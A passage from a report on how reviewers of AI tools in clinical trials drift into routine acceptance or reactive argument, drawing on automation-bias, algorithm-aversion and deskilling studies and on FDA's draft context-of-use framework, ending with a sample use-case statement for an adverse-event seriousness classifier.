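- threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

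Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a higher *c* means the person needs more evidence before reporting a target. In the mammography study, the false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. With these pooled figures, the formulas give a threshold *c* of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic. Sensitivity also falls, from 1.79 to 1.37, so the higher threshold may not be the whole explanation in that study.

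*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true average may be lower, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results.

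If the physician's threshold rose, a doubtful case would have to look worse than it used to before she overruled the label. A doubtful case might be a participant whom the hospital kept overnight "for observation".

Rarity may affect the safety physician less than it affects people in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after each item whether they were right, and safety physicians rarely find out that quickly. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rarer. A physician who did this would start calling borderline events serious, which would waste colleagues' time but be safer than overlooking serious ones.

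Over-reliance on a detection aid can make the problem worse. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes how both misses and false alarms increase when an aid for reading mammograms fails. A trial monitor could face the same difficulty with a tool that flags anomalous data, since a faulty value without a flag looks like one the tool has cleared.

### Less time for each report

If the number of reports doubles and the sponsor hires nobody, the physician has two and a half minutes for each report instead of five. She also loses review time if a manager has already promised the tool's time savings to another project. There is little experimental evidence that having less time would lead her to accept more wrong labels, although it seems obvious that it would.

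*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, with and without time pressure. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to match the advice. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure made no visible difference to that rate, though the errors seemed to become larger. The researchers had filtered out so much data that they used only descriptive statistics, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of time pressure.

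Caruso and colleagues likewise found no reliable link between time limits and the size of the threshold shift. They caution that tasks with strict deadlines often differ from other tasks in additional ways, such as having fewer items to search.

Review time probably matters most when the decisive fact is hard to find. A pathologist can take in an image at a glance, but a physician who stops after the first paragraph of a report will miss a hospital stay mentioned in the fourth. None of these experiments tested long documents, where a sponsor should expect short reviews to do the most harm.

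Using AI carefully can also take longer than working without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A company that introduces a tool to save time may be counting on its reviewers not to use it carefully.

### Seeing the tool's answer first

When reviewers see a label before reading the report, they tend to start from that label and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that a suggested answer can strongly influence even specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment's design and results.

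Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers prepared a rating to show next to each image, and the radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
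|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones. They do not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so some of the gap is probably the loss of help that a right suggestion would have given. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the product was simulated. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far above what a sponsor would accept from a safety classifier. This could bias the result in either direction, because frequent errors give readers more chances to be misled but also more reason to become suspicious.

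*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI advice. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. This is weak evidence that experience protects people, because there were so few readers at each level and the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

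Language models add another difficulty because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this makes people more likely to accept the answer, but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly. Those studies did show that physicians follow wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

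Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the entire difference came from the three flawed cases, the average loss on those cases was about twice the average across all cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult the model.

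These physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, knew about the weaknesses of language models and were free not to use one, so it is difficult to blame haste or ignorance for their mistakes. The researchers planted the errors in the advice themselves, so the fact that companies have since moved on from GPT-4o hardly weakens the result. As in the mammography experiment, though, the comparison group had correct advice, so the trial does not show that physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

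In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. The order of viewing seems to matter more. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who saw computer markings together with the mammogram and people who searched the mammogram first. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. A safety system that displays the label beside the unread report uses the riskier order.

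The order of opinions may matter less when the advice is good. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

### Loss of skill

A physician must be able to classify reports herself to disagree with a label. If that ability weakens while the tool does most of the classifying, she becomes less able to recognise its errors even when she does check.

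The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study in 2025 of experienced endoscopists whose centres had introduced such software. When working without it, these doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

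*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find such a loss. The study followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
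|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they used the AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, neither group differed reliably from its starting level. Six doctors had a lower detection rate in the last period than in the first, five had a higher one, and two stayed about the same.

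Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unassisted work during a period when the same doctors were using AI in other examinations, while Pedersen and colleagues measured unassisted work after they had removed the AI. Pedersen's team suggests that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. This is one possible mechanism for the loss, and it would be a change of habit more than a loss of knowledge.

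The Norwegian result also offers limited reassurance. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last period, one of them only 14. The result is statistically compatible with a moderate loss as well as a gain. The less experienced doctors would also have improved with ordinary practice over almost two years, which could have hidden a loss.

Like the doctors in the study by Budzyń and colleagues, a safety physician works with a tool that stays in place. She might recover her skill if the sponsor switched the tool off, but she needs that skill while it is running. A colleague who joins after the sponsor introduces the tool may never have classified reports unaided, and would then have no earlier skill to recover. The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about such a person, since even their least experienced doctors had already done 100 procedures.

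### What happens in one session and what happens over months

Routine acceptance develops over time, but the strongest experiments last a single session. They show that people follow wrong advice, but cannot show whether people follow it more readily after a year than in the first week.

| Evidence | Period | Kind of comparison | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | One set of 50 images | Experiment, right against wrong suggestions | Whether the ten correct ratings at the start caused the trust |
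| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 75 minutes | Randomised experiment | Whether the physicians would have learned to distrust the model |
| Evans and colleagues | Nine months in the clinic, then one laboratory session | Same cases, rare against common | Whether misses increased during the nine months |
| Budzyń and colleagues, colonoscopy | Before and after the clinics introduced AI | Before-and-after comparison | Whether something else changed in the same period |
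| Pedersen and colleagues | November 2021 to June 2025 | Before, during and after, in a fixed order | How much ordinary practice hid |
| MHRA, AI Airlock | About a year | Workshop remarks and case studies | Whether scrutiny fell, and by how much |

The colonoscopy studies cover months, but they measure how well doctors work without AI, not how carefully they check its output. Only the Airlock's entry directly concerns a gradual fall in checking, and it doesn't measure that fall. It is therefore reasonable to infer from several well-tested findings that reviewers become less careful as a tool proves reliable, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for automation bias within a session.

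A sponsor could test whether its own reviewers catch fewer errors over time by placing known wrong labels among the real ones at intervals over a year. Evans and colleagues inserted test cases into a working clinic, and no radiologist reported recognising one.

### When checking less is reasonable

Some decline in checking may be a sensible response to a good tool. Evans and colleagues think people are usually wise to be cautious about reporting very rare things. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial, pathologists examined lung tissue with the help of an AI model whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The study classed only 12 observations as strict harm from adopting a wrong prediction, and the pathologists' accuracy improved more often than it worsened. When a tool makes few errors,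 the total harm can be small even if reviewers accept a fair share of them.

The person does not always add much, either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Clinicians at the Airlock also acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription, so a tool that makes one error in 100 might be no worse than the person checking it.

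A simple calculation helps to show when less checking makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices if it is, *L* the loss she prevents by noticing, and *C* the cost of the check. Leaving aside the chance that she changes a correct output, the check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

For a report labelled "not serious", *p* is 4 in 804. Suppose that the physician notices 80% of wrong labels and that each check takes five minutes. The check is worth making if catching one serious event that would otherwise be missed is worth more than about 21 hours of her time. It clearly is for a possible liver injury in a trial where other participants are still taking the medicine. A company could reasonably stop looking for awkward sentences in training documents, because catching one isn't worth that much time.

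Routine acceptance can seem to justify itself. By the same formula, if the physician starts to skim and notices only 20% of wrong labels, the break-even point rises from 21 hours to about 84. The tool would still make as many mistakes, but the sponsor would have lost most of the benefit of her review. Because she would also correct fewer labels, someone who looked only at her correction rate might conclude that the review was no longer worth doing.

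The calculation also depends on knowing *p* for the kind of report at hand. A tool may be right 98% of the time on average but much less often at one hospital or for one type of event, as the packaging site in Bhandari's example shows. The physician's experience is mostly with common cases, so she may have good reason to trust the tool on headaches but almost none to trust it on a rare liver reaction.

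Her incentives also differ from the participants' interests. She saves five minutes each time she skips a check, but a participant bears the harm if she misses an event. Skipping a check may therefore be rational for a tired reviewer even when it is bad for the trial. In the United States, the sponsor must review all safety information regardless of the formula's result.

These objections are weaker when a company openly decides to check less. At the Airlock, the makers of DeepX AI, a tool that helps to triage skin lesions, explored whether a plan agreed in advance could let clinicians confirm fewer of its outputs in stages. Such a plan can state the error rate that justifies each reduction, and the company can reverse the reductions if the tool gets worse. When a physician gradually stops reading reports, the sponsor has no chance to set such conditions or reverse the change. The sponsor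 may also rely mainly on her corrections to learn how often the tool is wrong, so when they become rare, it may mistake her inattention for an improvement in the tool.

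## How review turns into argument over individual outputs

Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, by arguing over individual outputs without agreed criteria for judging them. The trouble usually starts before anyone has used the tool, because nobody has written down which decision it should inform or what would count as a wrong output. People then pay attention to an output only when it surprises them, makes extra work for them or comes shortly before something goes wrong. The most senior person in the room settles the argument, or people settle it months later, when they know how things turned out. Since nobody records a rule, reviewers have none to apply the next time they disagree.

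This kind of reactive argument can be mistaken for healthy scepticism. A team may still approve 39 outputs without thought and then spend an hour arguing over the fortieth.

### A hypothetical case: the hospital ranked 71st

In a hypothetical case, a sponsor uses an AI tool to rank 120 candidate hospitals for a heart failure trial that will run at 40 of them. Velocity Clinical Research's *Why Site Selection Needs a Data Reset* describes a real tool of this kind, which compares each site's past enrolment and experience with the trial's protocol.

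The trial team skims the list and accepts most of it. Then someone notices that a hospital from the sponsor's last three trials ranks 71st. The tool predicts that it will recruit six participants in a year, while the team expects twelve. The trial manager says that the investigator there always answers her phone and sends clean data. An analyst points out that the hospital is running two competing trials. Someone replies that the tool's recruitment data are two years old, and someone else adds that nobody has heard of the hospital it ranked ninth. After 40 minutes, the head of clinical operations says she trusts the investigator. The team keeps the hospital and drops the one ranked 40th, and the minutes read "site retained after discussion".

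The team may have been right to keep the hospital. But before the meeting, nobody had decided:

- What the score predicts. If it covers only recruitment, then clean data and a responsive investigator do not contradict it.
- What would make a score wrong. It could be a large miss at one hospital, or a top 40 that recruits no faster than the team's own choices would have.
- Which facts justify departing from the ranking. A research nurse who joined last month might, and a long working relationship might not.
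- Who owns the decision. The head of clinical operations had the last word, but no document gave it to her.
- Who considers the hospital that loses its place. Nobody at the meeting spoke for it.
- What happens to the complaint about old data, which could affect all 120 scores.

The hospital's actual recruitment will not do much to settle the disagreement. Suppose it recruits nine participants in its first year. If patients enrol at random and at a steady average rate, the chance of exactly nine is about 7% when the true average is six a year and 9% when it is twelve. The result hardly favours either side, so each can cite it as support at the next meeting. Results from many hospitals could show whether the team's exceptions were more accurate than the ranking, but only if the sponsor had kept the predictions and the reason for each exception.

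In site selection, both sides can find evidence for their position. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Beyond Prediction* (2025), in many trials 30% to 40% of sites reportedly still do not perform, despite newer analytics, and even experienced trial managers misjudge which sites will recruit. CenterWatch's *Why is there such inefficiency in site selection?* adds that study teams rely on institutional knowledge that is often out of date, and so miss sites they do not know. Sponsors often plan for some of their sites to enrol nobody (Clinical Leader, 2025), so one more failure might not prompt anyone to review how the team chose the site.

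*Beyond Prediction* draws on interviews with 21 industry professionals, which showed that sponsors may reject a CRO's site recommendations because of budget or strategy. These can be good reasons, but if a team argues about the score when its real reason is the budget, the next team will take the episode as evidence that the tool is unreliable. The article proposes a process in which a designated person accepts or rejects each recommendation at a marked point.

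### How well documented the pattern is

Practitioners have described review turning into argument over individual outputs more than anyone has measured it in clinical trials. Drawing on 20 years in the drug industry, Ballerini (2026) writes in *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control* that companies often define the reviewer's role poorly. Reviewers without enough expertise may then accept outputs without examining them, or reject valid ones because they misunderstand how the model behaves. She gives no figures and does not describe the same dispute recurring.

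Participants at the 2025 CTTI workgroup meeting reported a more basic source of confusion, which is that people in the industry call fixed rules, other deterministic tools and generative models all "AI". This complicates risk assessment and communication. In the hypothetical meeting, one person might have been thinking of a formula and another of a chatbot.

Nobody appears to have counted how often trial teams dispute AI outputs or how those disputes end. The evidence covers separate parts of how review turns into argument, and most of it comes from laboratories, courts and a child-welfare office.

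### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

People who see an algorithm make mistakes often stop using it, even when it makes smaller mistakes than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a name that comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Their paper, *Algorithm Aversion*, reports five studies in which people used real data to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done based on their applications. In most of the studies, some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, while others made their own forecasts, did both or did neither. All of them then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

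The model was more accurate in every study, yet participants who had seen it forecast were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and a person forecast, 610 (83%) saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. When the task was to predict how states ranked by number of airline passengers, the human forecasters' average error was nearly double the model's. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one.

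These participants were students and online workers who could earn small bonuses, and they had to accept or reject the whole model. A site-selection team can reject one score and keep the rest, which is a milder and often more sensible reaction.

Newer experiments suggest that the type of mistake matters. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments, one of them with a large language model. Participants avoided a tool more after a mistake that even someone with little expertise would confidently recognise than after an equally wrong but less obvious one. They reacted similarly to people who made blatant mistakes, so the reaction may have less to do with algorithms than the older term "algorithm aversion" implies. The work is a conference abstract and gives no effect sizes. If the finding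 holds up, a team could stop trusting a ranking tool because it listed a hospital that closed last year, but keep trusting it while it overestimated recruitment at every hospital in one country.

Professional training may not help much. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in rounds where participants could confirm the answer by eye, members of the public rejected correct advice from a decision aid 45.1% of the time, and a sample from the US Military Academy did so 44.4% of the time. The measure counts every failure to follow correct advice, so some of these rejections may reflect carelessness rather than distrust.

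The kind of task also matters. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) observes that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the right answer, and have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. By that division, a safety physician is more likely to approve labels by routine, and a site-selection team is more likely to argue about ranks. That seems plausible, though nobody has compared the two in a trial.

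Explaining the tool better will not necessarily reduce arguments over its outputs. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes employees who resisted an algorithm they could understand more than one they could not. They sometimes overruled the first because they could inspect how it worked. They accepted the opaque one more readily because they knew their peers had developed and tested it.

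Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on reducing the aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The largest effect, 0.55, came from changing the setting in which people use the algorithm. A sponsor should be careful with this literature, because success in these studies means that people accept the algorithm more. For example, Capogrosso and colleagues suggest testing the effect of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. In a safety department, that could stop the arguing by leading reviewers to accept outputs routinely.

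### Following the advice that fits

People may also accept outputs that support what they already wanted and dispute those that don't, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. In the hypothetical meeting, the team raised the age of the data only when the tool ranked a hospital they liked low, although every ranking they accepted relied on the same two-year-old data.

The evidence for this is thinner and comes from courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also cite research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human errors. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient and discount those that were mistakenly too harsh. Both findings fit selective adherence, but this interpretation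 requires inferring the judges' views before they saw the advice. In their own child welfare data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff's willingness to follow the tool differed by race or neighbourhood poverty in a way that worsened disparities.

Fear of blame may influence reviewers as much as their beliefs about whether an output is right. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges feeling less liable for a mistake when they had followed the algorithm's recommendation. Similarly, a trial manager who follows the tool's ranking can point to it if a hospital fails, but if she departs from the ranking, she needs some other protection from blame. This may be partly why such disputes go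 to the most senior person available.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

This matters because the evidence on whether overrides improve decisions is mixed. Much depends on what information the person has that the tool lacks.

The most encouraging study, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, looked at call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, who decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them risk scores from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the cases it rated most dangerous. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers later worked out the correct ones.

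The workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. When they investigated, the agency offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others, so the workers had identified real risk.

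They still investigated most of the wrongly marked cases. Unlike many reviewers, they heard the call itself, could open the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study examined past decisions, so it cannot show which of these advantages mattered.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found much worse results for bail judges in a large US city. They compared each judge's decisions with what the algorithm alone would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. The judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than chance. The peer-reviewed *Review of Economic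 Studies* published the work in 2025.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so counting overrides would not have told them apart. The good ones seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. The bad ones gave too much weight to things that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also began to detain more low-risk defendants after a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A sponsor would make the same mistake if it dropped a good hospital because another with a similar score had just failed.

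Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that doctors, too, departed from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of those departures.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before the current generation of models, and the average does not distinguish between people wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly accepting its output. Researchers have not closed the gap since. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026), a reflection based on a series of workshops, still treats it as a design problem.

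A capable reviewer can make a good tool's results worse. Suppose a tool that gives yes-or-no answers is wrong on 5 outputs in 100, and a reviewer overrules three of those five and one in ten of the 95 correct ones. She is six times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one, yet she corrects three errors and introduces nine or ten. For reports labelled "not serious", this could still be worthwhile, given the harm a missed serious event can do. For a hospital ranking, where wrongly excluding a hospital may be as bad as wrongly including one, it probably is not.

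### Telling useful dissent from reactive argument

A sponsor employs reviewers to disagree when the tool is wrong, so it cannot respond by discouraging disagreement. It can instead ask three questions about any dispute.

When the safety physician changes a label to "serious" because the participant spent a night in hospital, the argument is short, since the definition of "serious" existed before the report arrived and a colleague can check the report against it. The site-selection team had no such standard, and a written use case should provide one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise recommend defining clear standards for problematic behaviour, so that the people overseeing a system can interpret what they see.

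A reviewer's challenge may concern a single output or the tool itself. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people change the tool or how they work with it. The competing trials concern only the favoured hospital, whereas the old recruitment data are a fault in the tool. The team responded to that fault by moving one hospital up the list and left the other 119 scores unchanged.

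Ballerini gives an example of a well-founded challenge that starts from one output. A monitoring tool rates a site as normal although the site reports unusually few adverse events. A reviewer knows that the site has recently changed investigators and that overworked staff have been under-documenting symptoms, so she asks for an audit. Like the better judges, she has relevant information that the tool lacked. If the tool never receives news of staff changes, she has also found a weakness that could affect its ratings of other sites.

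**Does the dispute end in a recorded change?** The change might be a correction to the data, a new rule about which facts justify an exception, or a limit on where the team uses the tool. A reasoned decision to change nothing should also count, because it spares the next team the same argument. Recorded changes may also increase trust. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, and that they avoided it less when an algorithm's ability to learn was pointed out. Trial staff are not consumers, but they might argue less about a tool if they had seen an earlier complaint lead to a correction.

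A challenge can be right even when no existing standard supports it. In Bhandari's example of the packaging site, each rating looked reasonable by itself, so a manager who heard only complaints based on a written standard could easily have dismissed a justified one. After accepting such a complaint, the company would need to write the missing standard so that the next person to notice such a pattern does not have to argue the same case again.

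## Defining the use case before the tool is used

The site-selection team argued for 40 minutes because nobody had written down what the ranking was for or what would make a score wrong. A use case settles both points before anyone sees an output. It is a written statement of which decision a tool may inform, for whom, on what data and within what limits.

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is the most complete official guide to defining a use case for medicines. It covers AI models that produce information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA calls the use case the "context of use". The joint FDA and EMA principles also call for a clear context of use, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), but they do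 not explain how to write one.

### FDA's draft framework

FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft by November 2026. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called the document a draft in mid-2026, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* shows no final version among its entries from early September to 20 October. The agency was reviewing more than 1,400 comments in 2026, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's report *Regulators tout international efforts to set AI policies* (2026).

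The draft is not binding, but it is a good indication of what FDA's reviewers will ask. In its press release, FDA (2025) described the approach as consistent with how its staff had been reviewing applications, and the agency had seen more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016.

The framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
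4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, meaning evidence-based trust in how it performs in that context of use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The plan in step 4 describes the model, the data used to develop it and the tests. The sponsor should test the model on data that its developers did not use, and report confidence intervals with every performance figure. The sponsor should also test the model together with any person in the loop, as in the joint principles. FDA expects stricter criteria and more detail for riskier models.

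A model that falls short at step 7 may still be usable. The sponsor can test more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. The sponsor can also narrow the context of use or abandon it.

### From a question to a level of risk

The question of interest is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. In one of FDA's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some turned out to be at low risk. The sponsor's question of interest is which participants can safely go home.

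The context of use states the model's role and scope in answering that question. For Drug A, the role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. The scope is that the model alone determines who stays in hospital. FDA also wants the sponsor to state whether any other information will help answer the question.

Model risk combines two ratings, which the sponsor makes independently:

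- Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer, relative to the other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong answer would be. FDA recommends considering both the severity of the harm and its probability.

For Drug A, both ratings are high because nothing but the model informs the decision, and a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly. The model risk is therefore high.

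In FDA's other example, from manufacturing, an AI system uses images to check the fill level of every vial of Drug B, an injectable medicine in multidose vials. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before releasing the batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

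FDA wants sponsors to rate decision consequence without regard to how they use the model. A sponsor therefore cannot use a physician's check of the label as a reason to rate a seriousness decision low-consequence. The check can lower the model's influence, but only if it supplies separate evidence. The measurements for Drug B are separate evidence because they don't depend on the images. A physician also supplies separate evidence by reading the whole report, but almost none by glancing at the label and approving it. If she starts accepting labels routinely, the model's influence rises even though the approved document still rates it as low.

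These ratings apply to a specific use of the software, so they do not carry over to other uses. FDA applies similar reasoning to laboratory and computer methods that replace animal tests. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports that the agency's database of such methods includes a caution that inclusion in an earlier review is not general approval. Likewise, a vendor's claim that its classifier is "validated" means little to a sponsor until the vendor explains which decision it was validated for and on whose reports.

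### What the exclusions leave to the sponsor

FDA excludes two kinds of use from the draft. The first is drug discovery, the search for promising compounds before development begins. The second is operational work, such as internal workflows, resource allocation or drafting a regulatory submission, provided it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

That proviso makes the exclusion narrower than its examples suggest. The choice of hospitals affects which patients join the trial and how good the data are, even though ranking hospitals looks like resource allocation. A tool that drafts consent forms could leave out a risk that participants needed to know about. Software that flags anomalous data directly affects whether the results are reliable. The draft also seems to cover the safety classifier, because FDA's definition of regulatory decision-making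 includes actions that sponsors take under the agency's rules for investigational drugs.

A sponsor has to decide whether the exclusion applies or ask FDA, which invites early questions. In both cases, the sponsor must first write down what people will do with the output, so even an excluded tool needs a sentence or two about its use. The exclusion does not remove any duty under good clinical practice, so the sponsor is still responsible for a poor choice of hospital.

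Companies and researchers disagreed about where the boundary should lie. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, asked FDA to state that the excluded models are outside its authority altogether. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy noted that the scope seems to imply a broad idea of risk, while the examples focus on risk to patients rather than to the information behind a regulatory decision. This matters for a hospital ranking because its errors are more likely to weaken a study than to injure anyone.

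### What a usable statement contains

FDA's draft has no form to fill in, and its context of use covers only part of what a reviewer needs in a dispute. A usable statement would contain:

- The decision that the output informs, written as a question someone has to answer.
- The permitted uses and the forbidden ones. The likeliest misuses deserve a mention by name, because busy colleagues tend to assume that anything not forbidden is allowed.
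- The data and population for which the sponsor has evidence that the tool works.
- The other evidence that the reviewer must consult, which keeps the model's influence down.
- The standard for a wrong output, both for a single output and for the tool as a whole.
- The decision owner, by role.
- The people who may suspend the tool, and what staff do while it is off.
- The events that trigger re-approval.

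FDA's draft does not call for a decision owner or for someone with the power to suspend the tool. Both roles follow from the good clinical practice requirement that everyone's responsibilities for a computerised system be clear and documented.

### A statement for the safety classifier

For the hypothetical sponsor with 1,000 adverse-event reports a month, the full statement might read as follows.

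| Part | Seriousness label for adverse-event reports, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Decision informed | Does this report describe a serious event, as the trial protocol defines "serious"? |
| Permitted use | The safety physician reads the whole report and then opens the label. If the label differs from her own conclusion, she rereads the report before deciding. |
| Forbidden uses | Nobody uses the label to close a report, to decide when or how carefully to read one, to judge whether the medicine caused the event, or to compare hospitals or staff. |
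| Data and population | Reports in English, on the sponsor's standard form, about adults in its heart failure and diabetes trials. All other reports go to the physician without a label. |
| Other evidence | The full narrative, the investigator's judgement of seriousness and any attached hospital records. If these leave it unclear whether the participant stayed overnight, the physician asks the site. |
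| Wrong output | A label is wrong if it does not fit the protocol's definition, given the facts in the report that day. Facts that arrive later do not make it wrong. If colleagues disagree, another physician classifies the report without seeing the label or the first decision, and her answer settles the matter. Until then, the sponsor treats the event as serious. |
| Standard for the tool | In any quarter, the labels miss no more than 4% of serious events, and no more than 1% remain missed after the physician's review. |
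| Decision owner | For each report, the safety physician on duty. For the use of the tool, the head of drug safety. |
| Suspension | The head of drug safety or the head of the quality unit may suspend the tool for all trials. Any safety physician may suspend it for one trial for up to five working days without asking anyone. Physicians classify reports unaided while it is off. |
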